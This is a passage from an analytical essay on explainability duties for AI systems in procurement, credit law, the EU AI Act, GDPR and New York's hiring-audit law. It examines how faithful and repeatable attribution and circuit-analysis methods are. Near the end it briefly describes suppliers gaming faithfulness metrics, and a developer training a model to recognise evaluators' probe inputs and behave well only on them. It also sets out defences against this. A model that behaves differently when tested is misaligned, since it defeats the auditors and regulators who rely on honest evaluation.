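In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argues that a company adapting an LLM for an agency cannot see the model's architecture, training data or internal logic. The company therefore can't produce documents on the model's "decision-making processes" if the developer won't release them. The coalition adds that the large developers sell on standard terms that customers cannot negotiate and don't sign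 separate statements for each government contract.

It also objects to the paperwork. Under one reading of the June draft, a consultancy whose staff used a chatbot for ordinary office work would have had to log every use. The final clause addressed much of this complaint by exempting tools that suppliers use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

Some of the coalition's proposals would leave the government with very little information. One would let suppliers meet their documentation duties with whatever the developer already publishes. Developers write those documents for customers in general, so a claims examiner in Michigan is unlikely to learn from them why a system flagged a particular person. The coalition's better suggestion was that GSA could obtain information from developers by negotiating terms with them directly, and publish a list of approved companies.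 This would replace hundreds of weak negotiators with one that has real buying power.

The coalition also accepted that a supplier can document what it controls, including the instructions it gives the model, the checks on its document searches and samples of its outputs. This suggests that an agency can avoid much of the dispute over secrecy by testing whether the finished product helps its staff, without examining the model's internals. The supplier can run the same test before delivery, even if it did not build the model.

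### Rewriting the clause

Take the requirement "The system shall provide explainable outputs." In this invented example, a state unemployment agency is buying software that flags claims as possible fraud, and a human examiner decides what to do about each flag. The agency could replace the sentence with this acceptance test:

1. The users are 40 of the agency's claims examiners, each with two hours of training on the system.
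2. Each examiner reviews the files of the same 30 past claims that the system flagged and decides whether each flag is correct. A panel of three senior examiners has already settled the answers, and 10 of the flags are wrong. Half the examiners also see the system's explanations.
3. The evaluator measures the share of wrong flags that each group rejects, and the share of correct flags that it rejects by mistake.
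4. To pass, examiners with the explanations must reject at least 70% of the wrong flags, and at least 15 percentage points more than examiners without them. They must also reject no more than 15% of the correct flags.
5. For 200 other flagged claims, each explanation must name a change to the claim that would remove the flag. The evaluator makes the change and runs the system again. The flag must disappear at least 90% of the time.
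6. The agency withholds 20% of the price until the system passes. If it fails, the supplier has 60 days to correct it and pays for a second test with new claims. After a second failure, the agency may reject the system and recover its money.

The fifth item guards against explanations that are convincing but false. Suppose the system reports that it flagged a claim because an employer recorded wages of $1,840 in a week for which the claimant reported none. The evaluator deletes the wages and runs the claim again. If the flag remains, the explanation was wrong or left out something important. The check doesn't require the source code or weights, so a supplier can't refuse it on grounds of secrecy.

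The agency should base the share of wrong flags on a pilot, since DARPA's user studies suggest that too many errors would make the explanations look better than they are.

Forty examiners are enough to detect a large benefit but not a small one. Each group makes 20 × 10 = 200 decisions about wrong flags. Suppose examiners with explanations would, over many trials, reject 80% of them, and the others 65%. If every decision were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, would be

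√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

An examiner's decisions tend to resemble each other because some people are more suspicious than others. If the correlation between decisions by the same examiner is a modest 0.1, the standard error rises to about 6 points. A system with a true benefit of exactly 15 points would meet the 15-point requirement only about half the time, while one with a true benefit of 25 points would meet it about 95% of the time. A supplier should know these odds before it signs. An agency that wants to treat borderline systems more fairly can recruit more examiners or lower the pass mark.

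The next table estimates the cost from assumed hourly rates that include overheads. Each examiner spends two hours in training and 12 minutes on each claim.

| Work | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 examiners, 8 hours each | 320 | $60 | $19,200 |
| Panel of three, 30 hours each | 90 | $90 | $8,100 |
| Independent evaluator | 150 | $150 | $22,500 |
| Engineer for the 200 changed claims | 40 | $150 | $6,000 |
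| Total | 600 | | $55,800 |

Kim and Kesari put the median value of a state AI contract at about $1 million, so the test would cost 5% to 6% of a typical contract. For a system as large as Michigan's replacement for MiDAS, it would cost less than 0.1% of the contract. For a $50,000 purchase, the test would cost more than the software, and the agency would need a much simpler one.

Running the full test every year of a seven-year contract would cost about $390,000, or 39% of the median contract. The agency could instead run the full test once and repeat only the engineer's check in each of the other six years, for a total of about $92,000. It would then need a rule for when an update is large enough to bring the examiners back. One possible trigger is in GSA's final clause, which requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that makes an LLM's outputs significantly more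 biased, less truthful or less safe. A change that only made explanations less accurate might not qualify, so the agency would have to add that case.

A supplier cannot repair a model it doesn't own, but if its product fails, it can rewrite the explanation screen, choose another model or decline to bid. Some small companies would probably decline, and others would raise their prices to cover the risk of failure. An agency has to decide whether better explanations are worth fewer bids and higher prices. They may well be for a tool that can lead to an accusation of fraud, but probably not for one that sorts incoming mail.

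This test also works only if the system does one well-defined job. A general chatbot might help the same agency write letters, summarise rules and answer questions from the public, and no single set of 30 cases could cover all of that. The agency would have to pick the uses where a misunderstood answer could do the most harm and write a test for each.

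## An explanation owed by law: credit, hiring and the EU AI Act

A state agency can write an acceptance test into a contract, but a person rejected by a bank or employer usually has no contract to rely on, so any right to an explanation has to come from legislation. American and European lawmakers have created several duties to inform such people, or the firms and authorities that deal with AI systems on their behalf. These duties differ in what an inspector would need to check compliance.

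| Duty | Who receives the information | What they receive | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refused borrowers | The specific principal reasons | The notice, the application and a way to rerun the model |
| EU data-protection law | People subject to automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved | The same, and a view on whether a layperson could follow it |
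| EU AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | Firms that use the system, and the authorities | Instructions and technical documents | An agreed meaning of "sufficiently transparent" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | An agreed meaning of "clear and meaningful", and evidence of how staff used the output |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Job applicants and the public | A comparison of selection rates between groups | Hiring records and a calculator |

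The last duty is the easiest to check, yet researchers who looked for the published comparisons found very few.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The American duty on lenders is the oldest. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application and, in many cases, when they close an existing account or worsen its terms. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to give specific reasons and to state the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, explains in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

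The rule legally requires explanations to be faithful, so a lender breaks it by giving a believable reason that its model did not use. The notices are meant to expose discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

But the lender does not have to explain why a factor predicts default. It may tell an applicant that their profession counted against them without explaining why. Regulation B also does not set a test for whether applicants understand the notice.

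Under another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that has used a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four, in order of importance. The lender must still give its own reasons under Regulation B. Together, the two duties could partly solve the problem with IBM's winning entry in the FICO contest, which relied on an unexplained "external risk estimate". If that estimate counted as a credit score, refused applicants would learn which factors had lowered it.

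### How a lender gets from a model to a reason

A lender that uses a scorecard can compare an applicant's points on each factor with an average. The official commentary on Regulation B lets the lender take that average from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. In this invented example, the choice of average changes the main reason the lender gives.

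| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 62 | 66 |
| Use of credit card limit | 55 | 72 | 84 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 49 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is on missed payments (22 points) when compared with people who narrowly passed, but on card use (29 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers describe the scorecard accurately, because the "principal reason" depends on the comparison chosen. A lender could list every factor if there were only three, but has to choose when there are several hundred. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

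A complex model has no column of points to compare, so lenders often use feature attribution. SHAP, a common tool, is based on Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the players. SHAP adds the applicant's inputs one at a time to a typical case, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the model's output.

A hypothetical credit model with two inputs, missed payments and card use, gives a typical applicant a 10% risk of default. Missed payments alone would raise the risk to 18%, and heavy card use alone would raise it to 14%. The refused applicant has both, and the model gives them a 34% risk.

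missed payments: ½ × [(18 − 10) + (34 − 14)] = 14 percentage points

card use: ½ × [(14 − 10) + (34 − 18)] = 10 percentage points

The two shares add up to 24 points, the whole difference between this applicant and the typical one. Missed payments would come first on the notice. With many inputs, trying every order would take too long, so the software usually samples some of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

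An accurate list of reasons for refusing credit is not always good advice. If the lender approves anyone whose risk is below 15%, it would approve this applicant without the missed payments, since the risk would be 14%. Cutting card use to a typical level would leave the risk at 18%, so the lender would still refuse.

Related inputs cause another difficulty. If a model uses both the number of missed payments and the time since the last one, the software may divide their combined effect between them. Each could then rank below card use, even though missed payments mattered more overall. Lenders can deal with this by grouping related inputs before ranking them, but somebody has to decide which inputs belong together.

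Finally, the lender has to turn the highest-ranked inputs into words. Even after a perfect calculation, the notice can be false if the lender picks a vague or ill-fitting phrase from a standard list.

### What the consumer bureau said and then withdrew

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms owe the same notices as any other lender, even if they do not understand their model well enough to write them. A lender in that position would have to change the model or stop using it for credit decisions.

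The bureau's 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking the closest item on Regulation B's sample checklist of common reasons when it was not the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might need to state the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

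These examples gave an inspector something definite to look for. But the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the bureau's reasons included a plan to reduce enforcement where other federal and state regulators already had authority.

The duty still stands. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no new legal requirements, and withdrawing them did not repeal the statute or Regulation B. Under Regulation B, ticking the closest factor on the form is still not enough if the lender did not use that factor. The regulation also retains an older example of how specific a reason must be: a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

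Lenders can more easily dispute the examples about professions and shopping, because those were the bureau's reading of the rule. State attorneys general, bank regulators and private plaintiffs can still bring cases. An applicant can easily see that a notice is missing or vague, but usually cannot tell whether a specific reason is true, because that requires access to the model. Less federal inspection therefore most weakens the requirement that reasons be accurate.

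### Tests of the explanation tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, worked with researchers at Stanford University's business school to test whether commercial tools can find the right reasons. Seven technology companies took part in the study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which first appeared in 2022. The researchers applied the companies' tools and open-source methods to credit models ranging from simple regressions to complex neural networks.

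They examined whether the tools identified inputs that affected the model's decision, whether different tools agreed, and whether the information would be useful to lenders and applicants. One way to check the first point is to change the inputs a tool names and see how far the prediction moves. For example, if changing four named inputs cuts an applicant's predicted risk from 34% to 16%, while changing four others chosen at random cuts it only to 31%, the tool has identified inputs that matter to the prediction.

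Some tools reliably found such inputs, even in complex models. Others did worse, and no tool was best on every test. Tools also identified different inputs for the same refusal, so the reasons an applicant receives can depend on which product the lender bought. These differences are not always mistakes, since two related inputs may carry nearly the same information.

The study is good evidence that a complex model does not by itself prevent a lender from giving accurate reasons. It also gives reason not to treat buying a well-known tool as proof of compliance. The researchers tested tools, not the notices banks sent to applicants, so their results cannot show how often real notices are wrong.

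A bank examiner could adapt the method by drawing a few hundred past refusals, changing the inputs cited as reasons for each one and rerunning the model. Regulation B sets no pass mark for such a test, but if changing those inputs moved the prediction no more than changing inputs chosen at random, the lender would find it hard to argue that they were the principal reasons.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

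The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on both the supplier of an AI system and the firm that uses it. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" that the firm using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. They must also provide instructions. This information is meant for the firm, such as a bank that buys a scoring system, rather than for the bank's customers.

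Annex IV lists the technical documents that a supplier must prepare for the authorities. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, these must include the system's general logic, its main design choices, what the designers wanted it to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. An inspector can easily check whether each heading has text under it, but will find it harder to establish whether the text is true. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests one kind of technical evidence that a supplier might offer.

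Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a firm or public body uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

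Article 86 covers more kinds of decision than American credit law but is less exact. A lender might tell a rejected applicant, "The AI system gave your application a low score, and an officer considered the score together with your income." This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but gives no reason for the score. Regulation B would require the lender to name the factors behind the refusal, while a European lender could argue over how much detail a "meaningful" explanation needs.

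Legislators postponed much of this in July 2026. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved several dates but did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the new schedule.

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
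| Article 86, according to the general rule on dates | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 and Annex IV for the uses in Annex III, such as credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 and Annex IV for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by high-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

The duties already in force mostly concern disclosure. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that suppliers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Other rules cover synthetic images, sound, video and text. So a customer may learn that a chatbot is an AI system without learning how it reached an answer.

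Article 86 falls outside the postponed chapters, so on paper the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to credit or hiring until December 2027, and neither does the duty to tell people that such a system played a part in a decision about them. Until then, many people will have no way to know that they could ask for an explanation.

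The amended rules also exempt the operators of most high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank with a scoring system in use today could argue that this exemption covers Article 86 too. The argument follows from the wording, but accepting it would leave almost nobody able to use a right that is formally in force. A court may have to decide whether legislators intended that.

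Under the exemption, a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting Article 13. Public authorities have a deadline in 2030, but private firms have none as long as the design stays the same. The rule spares suppliers from rebuilding products that were lawful when they sold them, but it also gives them a reason to release systems early and to avoid improvements that would count as significant.

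### The missing definition of "sufficiently transparent"

Article 13 does not specify what a user should be able to predict, notice or correct. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that the Act gives no specific rules, techniques or enforcement mechanism for explainability in audits. They see some benefit in this, because developers can try different methods, and a law that named SHAP in 2024 might have tied firms to a poor tool.

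Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, with an original deadline of April 2025. One of the drafts covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, suppliers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In practice, the committee that writes the transparency standard will decide much of what Article 13 means.

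The standards came too late for the original start date. According to the amending law, the start date was postponed because of this delay and because member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities. The law makes the Commission responsible for having standards and other guidance ready in time. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

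The delay is defensible, because suppliers would otherwise have had to guess what the standard would require, and authorities that did not yet exist could not have enforced it. But more time will help only if the standard contains a test, such as requiring a supplier to show that trained loan officers catch a stated share of the system's mistakes. If the standard requires only a description of the system's transparency features, suppliers will be able to comply with well-organised documents that are of no use to anyone.

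Suppliers of hiring and credit systems will do most of the checking themselves, by assessing their own compliance before sale. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documents, and any outside assessor involved must accept it.

National authorities can investigate later, order corrections and impose fines. They can also challenge a supplier that has classified its own system as not high-risk, and fine one that did so to avoid the rules. It is harder for suppliers to classify credit and hiring tools this way, because the Act always treats a system in Annex III as high-risk if it profiles people. The authorities still have to find the misclassified systems, and a supplier that wrongly believes it is exempt has little reason to draw attention to itself.

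### What the Court of Justice requires

Europeans already have another right to an explanation, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, its Article 15 has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

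A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which cited trade secrets and would not fully explain the result. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. The authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice.

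The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would satisfy the duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

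An evaluator can test such a statement by rerunning the model, as in the acceptance test for fraud software. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, as Regulation B does. But the Court did not say how to measure intelligibility, so an authority must still judge whether an ordinary customer could follow the explanation.

The Court held that the company does not have to give its algorithm to every customer who asks, but it cannot refuse an explanation merely by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that trade secrets prevail.

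This procedure would have helped in disputes like the one over Houston's teacher scores, where outsiders could not verify a secret method. But it is slow. The customer waited more than five years after the 2019 ruling for the Court to interpret her right, and someone who is refused a cheap phone contract will seldom pursue a case that far. Most people depend on firms complying with a first request, and some of the Swedish home insurers did not.

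The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 could fill the gap this leaves, because it covers decisions in which a human official uses an AI system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a refused borrower may first have to work out which of the two laws applies.

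### New York's simple ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 avoids most of these problems of definition. It covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but does not have to explain any individual decision.

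At the centre of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

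The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still satisfy the audit requirement, although that figure might help someone sue for discrimination under another law. The employer has to measure and publish the ratio, which should make the requirement easy to meet and check.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

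Those figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because some will not have used a covered tool. If 100 of the 391 employers used one, the 18 reports would mean that 18% complied. If only 20 did, the rate would be 90%. The study's most important finding is that an outsider cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Under the city's definition, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer's software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 100 files, the software has effectively rejected 1,900 people. But the employer may decide that the recruiter's judgement counts for more and that it therefore owes no audit. It does not have to publish that decision or tell the city about it.

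The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they do not know exists, and those who tried might not have got through. When the auditors called the city's helpline with questions about such tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

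The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors did not establish that each was a breach, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were missing much of what it was supposed to find.

Penalties are also modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation. An employer worried that a poor ratio would invite a lawsuit may see publishing it as riskier than staying silent.

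New York's experience shows that a measurable criterion is not enough when a firm decides for itself whether the law covers it and nobody checks. American credit law is stronger in this respect, even though a reason is harder to verify than a ratio. A lender that refuses an applicant owes them a notice, whatever software it used. The applicant knows about the refusal, so if no reasons arrive, they have evidence of a violation.

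The city could make missing audits easier to notice by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a short description of how it screens applicants. The department could then check a random sample of the statements each year, including by looking at the hiring software's settings and the files that recruiters never opened.

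## Whether an explanation is true of the model and can be repeated

An inspector who obtains an explanation under one of these laws still has to decide whether to rely on it. An evaluator should check separately whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether it has two other properties, because it can have one of the three without the others.

- **Repeatability** is whether two competent analysts who explain the same model reach compatible accounts.
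- **Usefulness for correction** is whether people can use the explanation to find or repair the model's errors.

An explanation can be repeatable without being true of the model. Suppose a bank explains every refusal with the words "low income". Anyone who follows the bank's practice will give the same explanation, but it is false if the model ignores income. The highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined helps users catch errors without describing the model at all. An explanation can also be true of the model and still depend on who produces it, as can happen with a very simple credit score.

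### Two correct explanations of one score

A lender's model gives 10 risk points to anyone who has both late payments and high card use, and 0 points to everyone else. To divide an applicant's 10 points between the two inputs, Shapley attribution, the method behind SHAP, starts with a baseline applicant and changes one input at a time to match the real applicant. It then averages what each input adds over every possible order of changes. The result depends on which baseline is used.

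| Baseline applicant | Order of changes | Points from late payments | Points from card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither problem | Late payments, then card use | 0 | 10 |
| Has neither problem | Card use, then late payments | 10 | 0 |
| Has neither problem | **Average** | **5** | **5** |
| Already has late payments | Late payments, then card use | 0 | 10 |
| Already has late payments | Card use, then late payments | 0 | 10 |
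| Already has late payments | **Average** | **0** | **10** |

Both calculations are correct. The applicant's late payment and card use matter equally when the comparison is with someone who has a clean record, but only card use explains the difference when the other person also paid late. A lender could defend either comparison, but it would give two reasons for refusal with the first and one with the second.

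Lenders often compare an applicant with a whole group. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that the resulting attribution is the average of the attributions against each member of the group. If 70% of the group have neither problem and 30% have only late payments, late payments receive 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 points and card use receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5.

Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for an explanation to choose the comparison deliberately. They tried this on a model that predicts loan defaults and had rejected a borrower with a high income. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio seemed to contribute nothing to the rejection when the comparison was with all applicants, but each contributed two or three percentage points of predicted risk when it was with accepted applicants only. The number of recently opened accounts contributed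 the most in both comparisons.

The main reason given for a refusal can also change with the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a lender and compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed, one chosen at random and the other made up of those whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Switching groups changed the main reason for 32% of refusals.

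One of these applicants had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. In the comparison with the random group, late payments were the leading reason, and card use contributed almost nothing because the group's average use was also 53%. In the comparison with the similar group, card use became the leading reason because everyone in that group had also paid late but their average card use was 27%. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

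Because the data were simulated, the true formula for risk was known. Replacing the lender's model with that formula, while keeping the same comparison group, left the leading reason unchanged for 93% of applicants. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the stated reasons much more than the model's errors did.

American law gives lenders considerable freedom in explaining adverse credit decisions. Regulation B does not prescribe a single comparison group, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that lets the lender pick a reference point among the applications it would accept.

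Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that because a refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short, the lender should compare them with people close to the pass mark. This is a sensible default, but it wouldn't settle which comparison group to use, because both groups in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation were close to the pass mark.

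### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

An evaluator might hope to settle such questions by measuring which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight measures of faithfulness and found that they do not all check the same thing. Two common ones are easy to apply to the 10-point score:

- **Comprehensiveness** removes the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the score falls.
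- **Sufficiency** keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the score holds up.

The explanation "late payments" does perfectly on comprehensiveness, because removing the late payments lowers the score from 10 to 0. It fails completely on sufficiency, because keeping the late payments but removing the high card use also lowers the score to 0. If the model instead gave 10 points to anyone who had either problem, the two results would be reversed.

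Shanklin and colleagues don't think one of these measures is right and the other wrong. "The score depended on late payments" and "late payments were enough to produce the score" are different claims, and "late payments" alone could mean either. A requirement for faithful explanations is incomplete until its author decides which claim the explanation should support. The acceptance test for fraud software in the procurement discussion avoids this ambiguity by requiring the explanation to identify a change that would remove the flag, which an evaluator can check in only one way.

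A faithful explanation can also hide the error that most needs correcting. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley attribution assigns 2 units each to credit history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. If the record of card use is wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed item would, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

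### Earlier warnings and what followed

Researchers have known about several of these weaknesses for years. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a founding paper on saliency maps that look convincing but depend too little on the network they supposedly explain. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method by running it on a network with random or shuffled weights. If the map still looks the same, it cannot describe what the network learned in training. The problem persists, judging by the poor results of the 16 attribution tools that Casper and colleagues tested.

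The disagreement between explanation methods was harder to explain, because Shapley values seemed to offer a unique answer. A theorem shows that they are the only way to divide a total that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. Methods define absence differently, so they produce different Shapley values.

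Merrick and Taly showed how misleading the result can be with an invented model that recommends job applicants to a removals company. The model recommends every man and ignores lifting ability, but in the example's data every good lifter is a man. SHAP, as originally defined, gives sex and lifting ability equal credit for a recommendation, because learning that someone lifts well also reveals that he is a man. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would conclude that the model relied on sex half as much as it did. KernelSHAP, a common variant, correctly gives all the credit to sex.

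Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in a real model of diabetes progression. The model used three of ten available measurements, but the method that follows SHAP's original definition also gave credit to the other seven. Their version, Baseline Shapley, replaces an absent input with its value in a chosen baseline, as in the table above. It gives no credit to unused inputs, but it does not specify which baseline to use.

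*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) later proved limits on attribution methods with two properties: the attributions add up to the whole difference in output, and the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. SHAP has both properties. For models as flexible as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves.

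The theorem describes only what can happen, so it is consistent with FinRegLab's finding that some commercial tools reliably identified inputs that mattered. Its practical lesson is that an evaluator with a definite question can often do better by changing the inputs and rerunning the model many times.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit, which concerns retraining. Suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. If the lender retrains the model from a different random starting point, the new model may be just as accurate but rely mainly on the other input. A ranking of the inputs would then have to change order to be faithful, keep its order to be stable, and avoid ties to be complete, so no ranking can be all three. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker,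 and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits a general statement about which inputs tend to predict default. It is less suitable for a refusal notice, because the applicant is owed the reasons for a decision made with one model, and the average describes at least 25. A lender could solve this by also averaging the models' decisions. The theorem concerns rankings for a model as a whole, so the reasons for a single refusal could be either more stable or less stable than those rankings.

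A supplier who wants to deceive could exploit this freedom. A lender that did not want to mention postcodes could try different baselines until postcode dropped out of the listed reasons, and every calculation would still be correct. Shanklin and colleagues cite research warning that providers can select explanations that are difficult to contest. Suppliers could also manipulate the measures of faithfulness. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that it is possible to raise sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing a model's predictions or its explanations.

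A dishonest developer could fool tools that probe a model with artificial inputs by training the model to recognise those inputs and behave well only on them. An evaluator can make deception harder by fixing the baseline and the measure in advance, and by testing with real records that the supplier has not seen.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses of one model

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network by its internal parts and their causal roles. It might seem to avoid having to choose a baseline, because researchers examine the network itself. In August 2026 Mahale tested whether it produces repeatable statements of the kind a supplier might file under the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic.

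The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. It had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". Circuit discovery software searches the model's 32,491 internal connections for a subset, called a circuit, that accounts for this behaviour. Broadly, it estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried different information.

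An analyst who uses this software has to make seven choices, and Mahale took every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| The objective that the search uses to score connections | 6 |
| How to disable a connection, and which kind of altered text to use in doing so (two choices) | 22 combinations |
| The metric for how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour | 4 |
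| The threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| The wording of the prompts | 2 |
| The random sample of prompts | 5 |

The second row has 22 combinations because two ways of disabling a connection need no altered text, while five others each work with any of four kinds of altered text (2 + 5 × 4). Multiplying the options gives 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 analyses. Mahale had planned to include a seventh objective, but it crashed every time.

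The threshold rule selected no circuit in 8,279 analyses. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour came mainly from the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many of the model's parts. Mahale set the rules for judging the results before the main run.

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements:

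F = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

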